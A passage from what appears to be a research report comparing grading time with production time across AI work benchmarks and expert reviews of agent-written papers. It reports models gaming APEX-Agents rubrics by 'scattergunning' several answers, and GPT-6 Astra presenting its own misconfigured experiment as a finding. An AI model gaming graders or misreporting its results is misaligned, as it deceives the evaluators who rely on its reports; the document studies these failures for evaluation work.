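The audits also involve more work now. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues checked every accepted deliverable from the six agents in the main results, about 25 in total. The same check for Fable 5.2 alone would cover 99 accepted deliverables.

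The formula for average grading time gives a rough idea of the possible increase. If a rejection still takes 10.5 minutes and a pass takes an hour, the average at Fable 5.2's score is

0.413 × 60 + 0.587 × 10.5 ≈ 31 minutes.

Three graders would then need about 370 hours to evaluate one system, up from 137 in 2025. The hour is an assumption, and rejections have probably become slower too. But even 31 minutes per project is just 1.8% of the mean production time. A single grader would have to spend almost eight hours on each project to reach GDPval's ratio of 27%.

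## Criteria written in advance: SWE-Lancer, UpBench, ProfBench and APEX-Agents

The Remote Labor Index needs new human verdicts for every AI system it tests, so each new system adds to the human grading time. Other projects spend much of their expert time before grading starts, deciding what a good deliverable must contain. PaperBench's rubrics are the most laborious example. A program, a person or an AI model can then apply the criteria, and that choice determines how much human time each further deliverable takes to grade.

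A program grades the work in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, which *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a test of AI models on real freelance software projects that clients had paid for. Engineers wrote automatic tests for the jobs and checked them in advance, so grading another attempt takes computer time but almost no human time. The scores are only as reliable as the tests, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests can easily reject working code. The method also works only for deliverables that a computer can run, which rules out a translation or a marketing plan.

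### UpBench: freelancers write and apply the criteria

UpBench consists of 322 jobs that clients posted on Upwork, the marketplace that also supplied most of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The UpBench jobs are much smaller, and 90% of them have budgets of $10 to $200. Examples include translating a web page into Italian and compiling a spreadsheet of US banks.

A freelancer with experience in the field reads the job post and writes 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria. Each criterion is labeled critical, important, optional or pitfall (something the deliverable must avoid). Under the instructions, a client should be able to check each criterion in one or two minutes, and subjective words such as "professional" are not allowed. A freelancer then marks the AI's deliverable on every criterion and comments on each mark. The job counts as completed only if the deliverable passes all the critical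 and important criteria. If it fails, the AI can use the comments to try again.

VentureBeat reports that freelancers spent an average of 20 minutes on each review cycle, but does not explain how Upwork measured this. The figure does not appear in Yi and colleagues' paper, Upwork's press release or its web page on the benchmark. It is plausible, since checking 5 to 20 criteria at one or two minutes each would take 5 to 40 minutes. Yi and colleagues do not report how long the criteria took to write.

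The benchmark tested three models, which made about 970 first attempts and, based on the published success rates, roughly 620 second attempts. Grading them all at 20 minutes each would take about 530 hours. The paper thanks eight freelancers by name. If they split the grading equally, each would have spent around 66 hours on it.

UpBench has no reliable ratio of grading time to production time, because Upwork reports how many days projects lasted, not how many hours people worked on them. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour. At that rate, a $10 job would take 27 minutes and a $200 job nine hours, so a 20-minute review would take 73% as long as the work itself for the $10 job and 4% as long for the $200 job.

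Upwork has a commercial interest in the results, because it makes its money from freelancers' work. Its chief financial officer has said that the fear of AI replacing freelancers weighed on the company's valuation. The press release from Upwork (2025) leads with the claim that human feedback raised completion rates by "up to 70%". This figure is the relative gain for GPT-5, which rose 14 percentage points, from 19.6% of jobs to 33.5%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 39.8% to 51.2%. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the models try again without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

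Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer and a co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that working with an agent and working alone differ in time by "orders of magnitude". The published figures make this hard to believe for these jobs. If a 20-minute review were a hundredth of the time a freelancer needs alone, the job would take 33 hours, and few freelancers would work that long for less than $200. Only 18% to 23% of second attempts succeeded, so at 20 minutes per review, each additional completed job took between 86 and 111 minutes of a freelancer's time.

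UpBench did not measure how often two graders agree. Upwork says the freelancers who wrote the criteria also graded the work. This saves time, because the grader already knows the job, but a freelancer who misunderstood the client's request could make the same mistake in both the criteria and the grades.

### ProfBench: experts write the criteria and an AI model applies them

In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote the criteria and an AI model did most of the grading. The benchmark, from the chip maker Nvidia, has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, many of which call for a report of several pages. One finance task is to write an investment memo about an organisation that raises money for vaccines on capital markets. One criterion is that the memo should mention that breaching the organisation's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

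Each expert spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task, or 800 to 1,600 hours for the whole benchmark. This covers inventing the task, writing the criteria and marking three AI-written responses against all of them, so writing the criteria alone took less. It does not appear to include the reviewers' time, though they had to approve each stage and marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. The experts did not have to write the reports themselves, so these hours don't measure how long a report takes to produce.

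The experts' marks on the three responses total 7,347, which works out to about 31 criteria per task. Wang and colleagues used half of these marks to compare dozens of AI graders and chose gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It receives a response and one criterion, and answers yes or no. It isn't given the original request, because the experts wrote each criterion to make sense without it.

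Grading half the dataset this way cost $0.70, or about 0.02 cents per mark. PaperBench's SimpleJudge costs about 16 cents per criterion, 800 times as much. It processes roughly 70 times as much text for each mark and uses a more expensive model. In ProfBench, grading also costs much less than producing the work. OpenAI's o3 cost $48 to write 16 reports for each of 40 tasks, and grading those 640 reports would add about $4.

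Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by averaging two F1 scores, one for passes and one for failures. The AI grader scored 78.7 out of 100. They subtracted half a point because the grader slightly favored some models' responses over others', which left 78.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score was also 78.2, but its grading run cost $41.

Experts agreed with each other much more often. Two further experts marked 1,127 of the same items, and the agreement among the experts was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. With only two possible marks, chance agreement is at least 50%, so two experts must have given the same mark at least

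0.912 + (1 − 0.912) × 0.5 = 95.6%

of the time. They disagreed on fewer than one mark in 20, while the AI grader probably disagreed with them on about one in five. It did best in physics, with a score of 89.5, and worst in chemistry, with 68.9.

Despite these errors, the grader's overall scores for the three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points of the scores based on experts' marks, because its wrong passes and wrong failures largely cancelled out. It is therefore useful for comparing models' averages over many tasks, but not for deciding whether a particular report is sound. The results may overstate its accuracy a little, because Wang and colleagues used the same marks to adjust its reasoning effort for different subjects and to test it.

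### APEX-Agents: short rubrics for answers that are easy to check

Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor recruits experts to produce material for AI developers. It has a commercial interest in this kind of benchmark too, since it licenses more than 50,000 expert-built tasks, according to *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*.

Much of the preparation for *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) went into making the tasks realistic. Teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects for 5 to 10 days each, writing the emails, spreadsheets and slides that an AI agent later has to search. The paper does not give the size of the teams, but four people working eight-hour days would have spent 160 to 320 hours on a project. The average project supports 14.5 tasks, so that is 11 to 22 hours per task. The paper also does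 not give the hours spent writing rubrics or the cost of grading.

The rubrics are short, averaging about four criteria. Many tasks have a brief answer that takes a lot of work to find, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

Eight agents each tried every task eight times, which produced 30,720 attempts and about 125,000 marks. At one minute per mark, people would have needed around 2,080 hours. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the marking instead. Vidgen and colleagues tested it on 747 marks that experts had made independently, and it matched 98.5% of them. A grader that marked everything as a fail would have matched 71.6%, so this result is much better evidence of skill than the agreement rates for GDPval's AI grader.

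APEX-Agents' criteria probably explain most of its difference from ProfBench. Checking whether a message contains the right number is easier than checking whether a report makes a complicated point correctly. Brand and Burnham consider AI grading reasonable for APEX-Agents because its criteria are relatively objective.

A newer Mercor benchmark provides a comparison with individual experts. For Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, three experts each marked the same 1,687 criteria, and the majority decided the correct mark. All three agreed on 89.2% of the criteria. On the other 10.8%, one of the three was outvoted, so the average expert matched the majority

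1 − 0.108/3 = 96.4%

of the time. The AI grader, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, matched it 97.1% of the time. On these criteria it was about as accurate as a single expert, although Benchek and colleagues picked it from ten candidates using the same marks, which may have raised its result slightly.

| Benchmark | Criteria per task | AI grader compared with experts | Experts compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
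| ProfBench | about 31 | average F1 of 0.79 | at least 95.6% agreement |
| APEX-Agents | about 4 | 98.5% of marks match | not reported |
| APEX-Accounting | about 14 | 97.1% of marks match the majority | 92.8% agreement |

Vidgen and colleagues also had experts do 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, without having worked on them before. This took about 130 hours and uncovered a minor problem with the request, rubric or background data in 10% of the tasks. Experts had estimated an average of 1.70 hours for these tasks, 24% more than the actual average of 1.37 hours. The paper gives the error as 33%, but that figure appears to use the average estimate for all 480 tasks.

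An error of this size would also matter for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which rely on self-reported production times. If GDPval's times were also 24% too high, its grading ratio would rise from 27% to about 33%. The error could be smaller, though, because those professionals were reporting on work they had already done.

### How reuse spreads the cost

The expert time per graded deliverable is

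c/N + g,

where c is the number of hours experts spend on the criteria, N is the number of deliverables graded with them, and g is the human grading time that remains for each deliverable.

ProfBench took 10 to 20 hours per task, so c is roughly 15 hours. This is too high for the criteria alone, but someone also has to invent the task before the criteria can be used. If a person applied the 31 criteria at two minutes each, g would be about one hour, and with an AI grader it is close to zero.

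| Deliverables graded (N) | Expert time per deliverable, human grader | Expert time per deliverable, AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| 10 | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 1 minute | 54 seconds |

For a single deliverable, who applies the criteria makes little difference to the total time. After 15 deliverables, a human grader has spent as long applying them as the expert spent preparing the task, and beyond that grading takes more time than preparation.

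For its main results, ProfBench used each task's criteria to grade 448 reports, 16 from each of 28 model configurations. The 15 hours of expert time per task therefore work out to two minutes per report. At an hour per report, human graders would have needed about 18,000 hours to mark all 17,920.

UpBench is at the other extreme, with only about five attempts per job across its three models. A freelancer who spent two hours writing criteria would therefore have added 24 minutes to each 20-minute review. Upwork plans to keep replacing the jobs with new ones so that AI developers can't train their models on the answers. This also keeps the number of attempts per set of criteria low, because freelancers have to write new criteria for every new job.

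The formula leaves out the time needed to check an AI grader. APEX-Accounting's three experts made 5,061 marks for this purpose, which would take about 84 hours at one minute each. That is a small amount of time for a benchmark with thousands of attempts, but in a small evaluation that needs a new grader, it could cancel out the time saved by using one.

### When the criteria are wrong, incomplete or out of date

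The formula also gives every verdict the same value, even if the criteria are bad. One sample job on Upwork's website is a 500-word medical blog post. Its rubric lists a length of 621 words as a critical criterion and the exact title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat" as an important one. The freelancer seems to have described one particular post instead of the client's requirements. An excellent post with a different title would fail every time the rubric was reused.

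Another sample rubric, for the screens of a booking app, includes a criterion about turnaround time, although Upwork's instructions told freelancers to leave out deadlines. Having other experts do the task, as Vidgen and colleagues did, is a good way to find such problems. But at 1.37 hours per task, it takes much longer than reading through the rubric.

Even accurate criteria can be incomplete, which is why Mazeika and colleagues dropped rubrics for freelance projects. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favor quickly verifiable qualities and don't fully capture taste or polish. VentureBeat quotes Upwork's warning that completion rates don't show whether a client would pay for the work.

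Criteria that only check whether a deliverable contains something also reward longer deliverables. In ProfBench, GPT-5's score rose by 1.1 points when a setting made its reports about a third longer. This effect is small, but the same weakness became serious in APEX-Agents as models improved.

In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". For example, a model might give two valuations of a company, one using the average of some figures and the other using the median. The rubric only required the correct value to appear, so the answer passed, although a banker would normally have to choose one. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this.

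Repairing the benchmark took more expert work. Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times, and the company kept 240 of the original 480. Its researchers marked 1,407 criteria by hand to develop a new AI grader that fails scattergun answers. Bennett and colleagues do not report the hours. If each audit took one hour per task, the audits would add three hours to c, or about three minutes per attempt with 64 attempts at each task. The larger loss may be that earlier scores can't be compared with new ones, because the tasks and grader changed. The best score was 24.0% in January, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the new version. Models have clearly improved, but the two scores don't show by how much.

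The new grader also wrongly fails correct answers more often, with the rate rising from 5.3% to 8.0% in a test on 354 criteria. Bennett and colleagues accept this because the grader detects scattergunning far better and was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. The comparison may favor the AI grader, since the same team defined scattergunning, made the reference marks and tuned the grader to match them.

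A small error rate per criterion can have a large effect when an attempt has to meet every criterion. Mercor gives an average of 3.98 criteria per task for the new version. If the grader wrongly failed 8.0% of correct answers at random, a perfect attempt at a typical task would pass only

0.92^3.98 = 72%

of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 82.4% suggests that the real loss is smaller. The criteria in the test were probably harder to judge than most, or the errors may be concentrated in a few tasks. Either way, errors like these limit the highest score a model can reach, so they matter more as models approach it.

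## Research work judged by the people who know the question

Criteria written in advance work less well for open-ended research, because nobody knows beforehand what a good answer will contain. Journals and conferences instead send the finished paper to other researchers in the field. A few recent projects went further and had AI work graded by people who had already worked on the same question or regularly did the same task. These graders can spot faults that an ordinary reviewer would miss, but very few of them exist for any one question.

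### How long ordinary reviewers take

The best measurement of reviewing time comes from a study in which people, not AI systems, carried out the research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) covers 43 research ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. One researcher per idea had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with each idea.

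Carrying out an idea took an average of 103 hours, and a review took 52.5 minutes. One review therefore took 0.85% as long as the work it graded, close to the Remote Labor Index's 0.66%. Each project received about 4.2 reviews, which together took 3.7 hours, or 3.6% of the production time.

The ratio of review to project work is higher in dollars than in time. Researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per project, and reviewers earned $50 per review. One review cost 1.9% as much as the project, and the average of 4.2 reviews per project cost 7.9% as much. The flat fee may have lowered the time ratio, because it rewards reviewers for finishing quickly.

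Reviewers rated the quality of both the paper and the code. In 52.5 minutes they can hardly have rerun any experiments, and they probably read only a small part of the code.

Full-length papers presumably take longer to review than these short ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe outside reviewers who have "a few hours" for a paper in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* If that means three hours, and the research took three months of full-time work (about 500 hours), reviewing takes 0.6% as long as the research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

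Most journals and conferences don't pay reviewers, so ordinary peer review rarely has a price. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that peer review costs $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone, but gives no cost per review. An AI review from the commercial tool refine.ink costs about $60, more than the $50 that Si and colleagues paid for a human review, while an open-source alternative, OpenAIReview, costs about $4 per paper.

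Reviewers who spend so little time on a paper often disagree. NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 25% of papers. Two committees that accepted 25% at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the actual agreement of about 75% is only a little better than chance. Each committee's decision draws on several reviewers, so two individual reviewers would probably agree less often.

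### Faults that appear only when someone does the work

Reviewing a proposal is quicker than reviewing a finished project, but it can give the wrong answer. Experts scored the 43 ideas in Si and colleagues' study before anyone carried them out. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.4 overall and the human ideas 4.6, but the human ideas averaged higher once the projects were finished.

| Source of the idea | Score as a proposal | Score as a finished project | Change |
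|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| AI agent | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 |

With only 43 projects, the final difference in scores between human and AI ideas could be due to chance. But scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas after the work was done, and that difference is statistically significant, so experts had overrated the AI ideas more. Individual ideas' scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated.

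More careful reading might not have helped, because some weaknesses appear only in an experiment's results. Finding them took about 4,400 hours of research, compared with 158 hours of reviewing. An AI agent that runs its own experiments removes most of that research time, but someone then has to judge the quality of the experiments.

### Two papers reviewed by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Princeton University, had AI agents work on questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who already knew the subject in detail, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would NeurIPS submissions. The group calls this a shadow evaluation.

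The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to warn when TabPFN had become less accurate on new data, without using the correct answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to powerful processors.

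The lead authors filled in a conference-style review form with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions and scores. They rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1, the lowest possible score. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, chose the highest confidence level, which is for reviewers who know the related work well and have carefully checked the details.

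Kirgis and colleagues report that grading in this depth means spending "days on the review", but they don't give hours. If a review took two working days and the original research took three months of full-time work, the review would take about 3% as long as the research, several times the ratio for ordinary reviewers. Both durations are guesses. The original authors also had to spend time writing the agents' questions and helping set the agents' budgets.

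The agents' writing made the reviews harder. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions inscrutable and asked the agents for more readable ones before the authors graded them. Nguyen still could not quickly separate the important points from the noise. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the heavy hedging often hid what the agent had done.

### What the authors noticed

Some of the faults were obvious. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Finding the more serious problems took careful reading or knowledge of the field.

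| Fault | What a reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| The personality paper measures a trait by counting typical words, after training the model on text full of such words | Compare the measure with the training data |
| The personality results don't hold when the agent goes from five traits to ten | Check the additional experiments against the main claim |
| The TabPFN paper describes its alarm one way in the main text and another way in an appendix | Read both descriptions closely |
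| On one description the alarm is identical to a published method, and on the other it is part of a different published method | Know both earlier papers |
| The alarm beats two established methods on artificial data, but the paper never compares them on real data | Notice a missing experiment |
| The agent rebuilt one of those established methods, although the original code is public | Know that the code exists |

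The missing comparison matters because the alarm worked much worse on real data, where its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A reader who saw only the claim that it beat established methods would think much better of it.

Nguyen mainly objected to the paper's reasoning. The agent had tried a few ways of using TabPFN's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that none could. Nguyen called this "proof by example", but confirmed from personal experience that the particular signals the agent had tried don't work. Researchers often don't publish their failed attempts, so an outside reviewer may have to repeat them to learn this.

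The authors also praised parts of the work. Africa thought it was a significant result that a model could pick up the style of a misbehaving AI without giving very harmful answers. Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the TabPFN paper. Both were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found that the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches.

### AI reviewers on the same work

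The agents also had AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. These reviewers found many of the same faults that the authors did. For example, one objected that six failed attempts don't prove an approach is impossible, and another questioned whether a fixed list of words measures a trait or just the topic.

The AI reviews differed from the authors' reviews mainly in emphasis. The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. The AI reviews were also less specific about originality. The AI review called the TabPFN alarm off-the-shelf, while Nguyen named the two papers that had already described it.

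The AI reviewers were also too lenient. The separate agent mostly gave a "weak reject", while the authors gave a reject and a strong reject. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. The separate agent never accepted a draft, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence of skill. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

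A test on papers of varying quality gives a better idea of what AI reviewers can do. Klotzbücher and colleagues used 60 working papers in economics and social science from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations. The experts give each paper a percentile score on seven criteria and write a critique. GPT-5 Pro received each paper and the same instructions in a single request.

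GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that the model's ratings are comparable to an additional expert's. They also found that it used a narrower range of scores, covered some criteria less well than others and missed some concerns the experts raised.

A model can rank papers in the same order as an expert even if its scores are wrong. Suppose an expert rates three papers 20, 50 and 90, and a model rates them 55, 60 and 70. The rankings are identical, but a journal that rejects everything below 50 would reject one paper on the expert's scores and none on the model's. The lenient reviews of the agents' papers fit this pattern, because a reviewer that avoids extreme scores will rate very bad work too highly.

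As in GDPval, a grader could agree with each expert more closely than the experts agree with each other. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 and differ only by random error, a grader who knew each paper's true quality would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with either expert. An AI model that reached only 0.5 would be only as good as one more expert.

This may be enough for ranking many papers. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular paper is correct, since that can depend on a single concern that the model may miss.

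### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

Research organisations can also test AI on their own regular tasks, where the staff already know what good work looks like. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in February 2026 with tasks from his own job, and the AI agents failed all of them. Epoch AI argued at the time that more people should try this kind of subjective evaluation, because standard benchmarks keep having the same problems.

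In October, Epoch AI extended the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch AI marked the results against rubrics based on its standards for its own employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, because the missing items may be the hardest ones. They would have rejected or sent back all of these deliverables if an employee had submitted them.

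The models' mistakes show why the graders needed to know the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed the finding. The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake when it treated its own failed attempts as evidence that the task was impossible.

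In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A colleague can see the difference at once, but a hired grader would first have to study the examples and learn how much detail the organisation's readers expect.

Epoch AI left out one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving the task out makes the benchmark more useful for showing what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score, so 65% understates how well the models do on the full range of Epoch AI's work.

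Hong and colleagues say that evaluating these tasks takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Their summary doesn't give the graders' hours, identify who marked which task or mention an AI grader. Six models and 11 tasks make 66 deliverables, so the grading would take only about 130 hours even at two hours each. Most of the effort may have gone into preparing the tasks and rubrics.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

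Some research questions have a numerical answer, which reduces the need for expert judgment. In October, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. A program can measure that improvement, but it can't check whether the method is new or the agent has described it honestly. The article's subtitle says AI "will claim otherwise" about its ability to automate research.

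### Knowledge and bias

People who know a question this well also have a stake in it. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different approach to the same question. They also co-authored the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Africa remarked in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. That could be a real weakness or just a different way of answering the question.

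Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend and raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues also published the authors' reviews and invited other experts to judge the agents' work, although they had to withhold one agent's paper because the original research was still private.

A blind review would be a stronger check and would cost little. At the rate in Si and colleagues' study, four outside reviews of each paper would take about seven hours and cost $400, though full-length papers might need two or three times as much. Outside reviewers might miss faults that only an insider would recognise, but they could show whether the papers were as clearly below standard as the authors thought.

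### Why so few people can do this

The personality paper has seven authors and the TabPFN paper has four. At the time of the experiment, these 11 people were probably the only ones who knew the original results in detail, though other researchers could learn enough to review the agents' work. In GDPval, any nurse with enough experience could in principle grade the nursing tasks. PaperBench also needed the original authors to correct its rubrics, but other people and an AI model could then do the grading.

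Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed its own experts and days of their time. In two pilot runs, the agents produced such poor papers that the team didn't send them to the original authors. This was a sensible way to save expert time, but it meant non-specialists had to decide which work deserved a specialist's attention.

Each question can also be used only for a limited time. The personality paper is now public, so an agent with internet access could find its results. Its authors could still grade new attempts, but they could no longer be sure that an agent had reached the answer independently. Repeating the test means finding another unpublished paper and authors willing to share it.

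Grading time also leaves out the months these people spent learning the subject. Suppose an author has spent 500 hours on a question and needs 16 hours to review an AI's answer. A hired grader who had to gain the same knowledge by doing the research would need 516 hours for the first review. If the grader reviewed ten answers to the same question in total, the average would fall to 66 hours each. Reading the original paper would be much faster, but the grader would miss most of the authors' failed attempts.

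Si and colleagues' study suggests what it might cost to train such graders from scratch. Each of their 43 researchers spent about 103 hours on one idea, at a cost of about $2,660 plus computing. These researchers would have been well qualified to judge an AI agent's attempt at the same project, and probably more likely than the reviewers who spent 52 minutes to notice an experiment the agent should have run.

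## Grading time against production time across the cases

According to published figures, grading time ranges from 0.66% of production time in the Remote Labor Index to about 27% in GDPval. Only four projects publish enough numbers to calculate this ratio, and PaperBench's ratio depends on an assumed grading time. In the table, a settled verdict includes all the grades a project normally collects for one deliverable.

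| Project | Production time | Grading time | Kind of figure (production; grading) | Ratio, one grader | Ratio, settled verdict | Grading hours per AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 6.7 hours | 109 minutes | self-reported; logged | 27% | 81% (three graders) | about 2,000 to 3,600 |
| PaperBench | 48 hours, unfinished | 12 hours | tracked; assumed | 25% | 25% (one grader) | 720, if people graded |
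| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | 11.4 minutes | self-reported; average under a 20-minute cap | 0.66% | 2.0% (three graders) | 94 to 137 |
| Si and colleagues' research projects | 103 hours | 52.5 minutes | reported averages | 0.85% | 3.6% (4.2 reviews) | none, because people did the research |
| UpBench | unreported | 20 minutes | unreported; press report | unreported | unreported | about 180 |
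| APEX-Agents | 1.4 hours | unreported | timed on 96 tasks; AI grader | unreported | unreported | unreported |
| ProfBench | unreported | unreported | AI grader | unreported | unreported | unreported |
| Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations | unreported | "days" | unreported | unreported | unreported | unreported |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | unreported | unreported | unreported | unreported | unreported | unreported |

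### Two parts of the gap

GDPval's ratio of grading time to production time is 41 times the Remote Labor Index's, because GDPval's graders spent 9.6 times as long on a deliverable (109 minutes against 11.4) and the index's projects took 4.3 times as long to produce (28.9 hours against 6.7). If the index's graders had spent 109 minutes on each project, its ratio would have been only 6.3%.

The gap between GDPval and Si and colleagues' research projects is almost as large, at 32 times, but most of it comes from production time. The research projects took 15 times as long to produce as GDPval's tasks, while their reviewers spent about half as long as GDPval's graders.

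The index's production times are long partly because of the kind of work it contains. Brand and Burnham looked at its ten public projects and concluded that multimedia work involves many fiddly details that do take people time. One freelancer reported spending 30 hours arranging a song for a particular set of instruments, and a grader can listen to the result in a few minutes. A GDPval task, by contrast, might ask for a price quote in a spreadsheet. A professional can write one in far less than 30 hours, but a grader has to check the figures against the price list.

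### The choice of average

The ratios also depend on how a project averages its times. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, shows that dividing one average by another gives long tasks more weight. In Lijo's reanalysis of METR's experiment with software developers, AI slowed them down by 19% or 24% on the same 246 tasks, depending on the summary used.

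A few very long projects pull the index's 0.66% down, so the average of the projects' individual ratios would be higher. The Center for AI Safety reports that the index's production times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed shape in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If every verdict took the same time g, the average of the individual ratios would be

g × M / m²,

where M is the mean production time and m is the median. For the index, that is 0.19 × 28.9 / 11.5², or about 4.2%.

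GDPval's published quartiles (2.4, 5 and 10 hours) fit the same shape, so the formula can also give a rough figure for GDPval, using the mean of 9.49 hours from the same table.

| Way of averaging | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grading time / mean production time | 27% | 0.66% | 41 times |
| Mean grading time / median production time | 36% | 1.7% | 22 times |
| Average of individual ratios (estimate) | 69% | 4.2% | 17 times |

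The last row probably overstates both ratios, because short tasks should be quicker to grade than long ones. Still, the index's ratio changes sixfold depending on which average is used, and a large gap remains in every row.

GDPval's 109 minutes also covers only first-time gradings, while the index's 11.4 minutes is an average over its gradings in general. If GDPval's average over all comparisons was close to one hour, this difference explains a further factor of up to 1.8.

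### Verdicts, caps and expertise

Grading takes longer when the verdict is more detailed. This may explain why PaperBench took so long, since its graders had hundreds of criteria to mark. It can't explain the gap between GDPval and the index, because graders in both projects gave an overall judgment with a written justification.

The index's 20-minute cap limited its ratio of grading time to production time to about 1.2%. Most graders finished early, but the cap may still have influenced their pace. They used 57% of the 20 minutes on average, and 58% of the 30 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues allowed for comparing two AI systems. Graders may have adjusted their effort to the time available, or the researchers may have chosen both limits well. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing different limits on the same job.

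Expertise could shorten grading, because a specialist knows where to look, or lengthen it, because a specialist notices more that needs checking. The index's use of some non-specialists might have contributed to the gap, but expert grading doesn't always produce a high ratio. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study were researchers, and their ratio was 0.85%.

That study also shows that the ratio can be low without a tight cap, non-specialist graders or obviously broken work. Its reviewers spent far longer than 20 minutes, and they judged finished projects that people had worked on for about 100 hours. Any of these three factors could still have lowered the index's ratio further, but the index differs from GDPval in all three, so we can't tell from the published averages how much each one contributed.

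### How the quality of the work affects grading time

The index's graders could stop at the first fatal flaw, so bad work was quick to grade. Under other rules, bad work can take longer to grade than good work. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters scored short AI answers on several qualities, and high ratings took less time than low ones. Raters had to point out specific problems whenever they gave one of the two lowest ratings, which explains some of the difference. But the same pattern appeared among the better ratings, which didn't require this.

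Lijo's model of checking helps explain how quality can have both effects. A worker looks for a fault in an AI draft, and finding one takes κ minutes on average if it exists. The worker stops once the remaining chance of a fault is too small to justify more searching. In the version where the worker also stops on finding a fault, the longest worthwhile search is

V = κ × ln(odds of a fault / odds at which checking stops paying),

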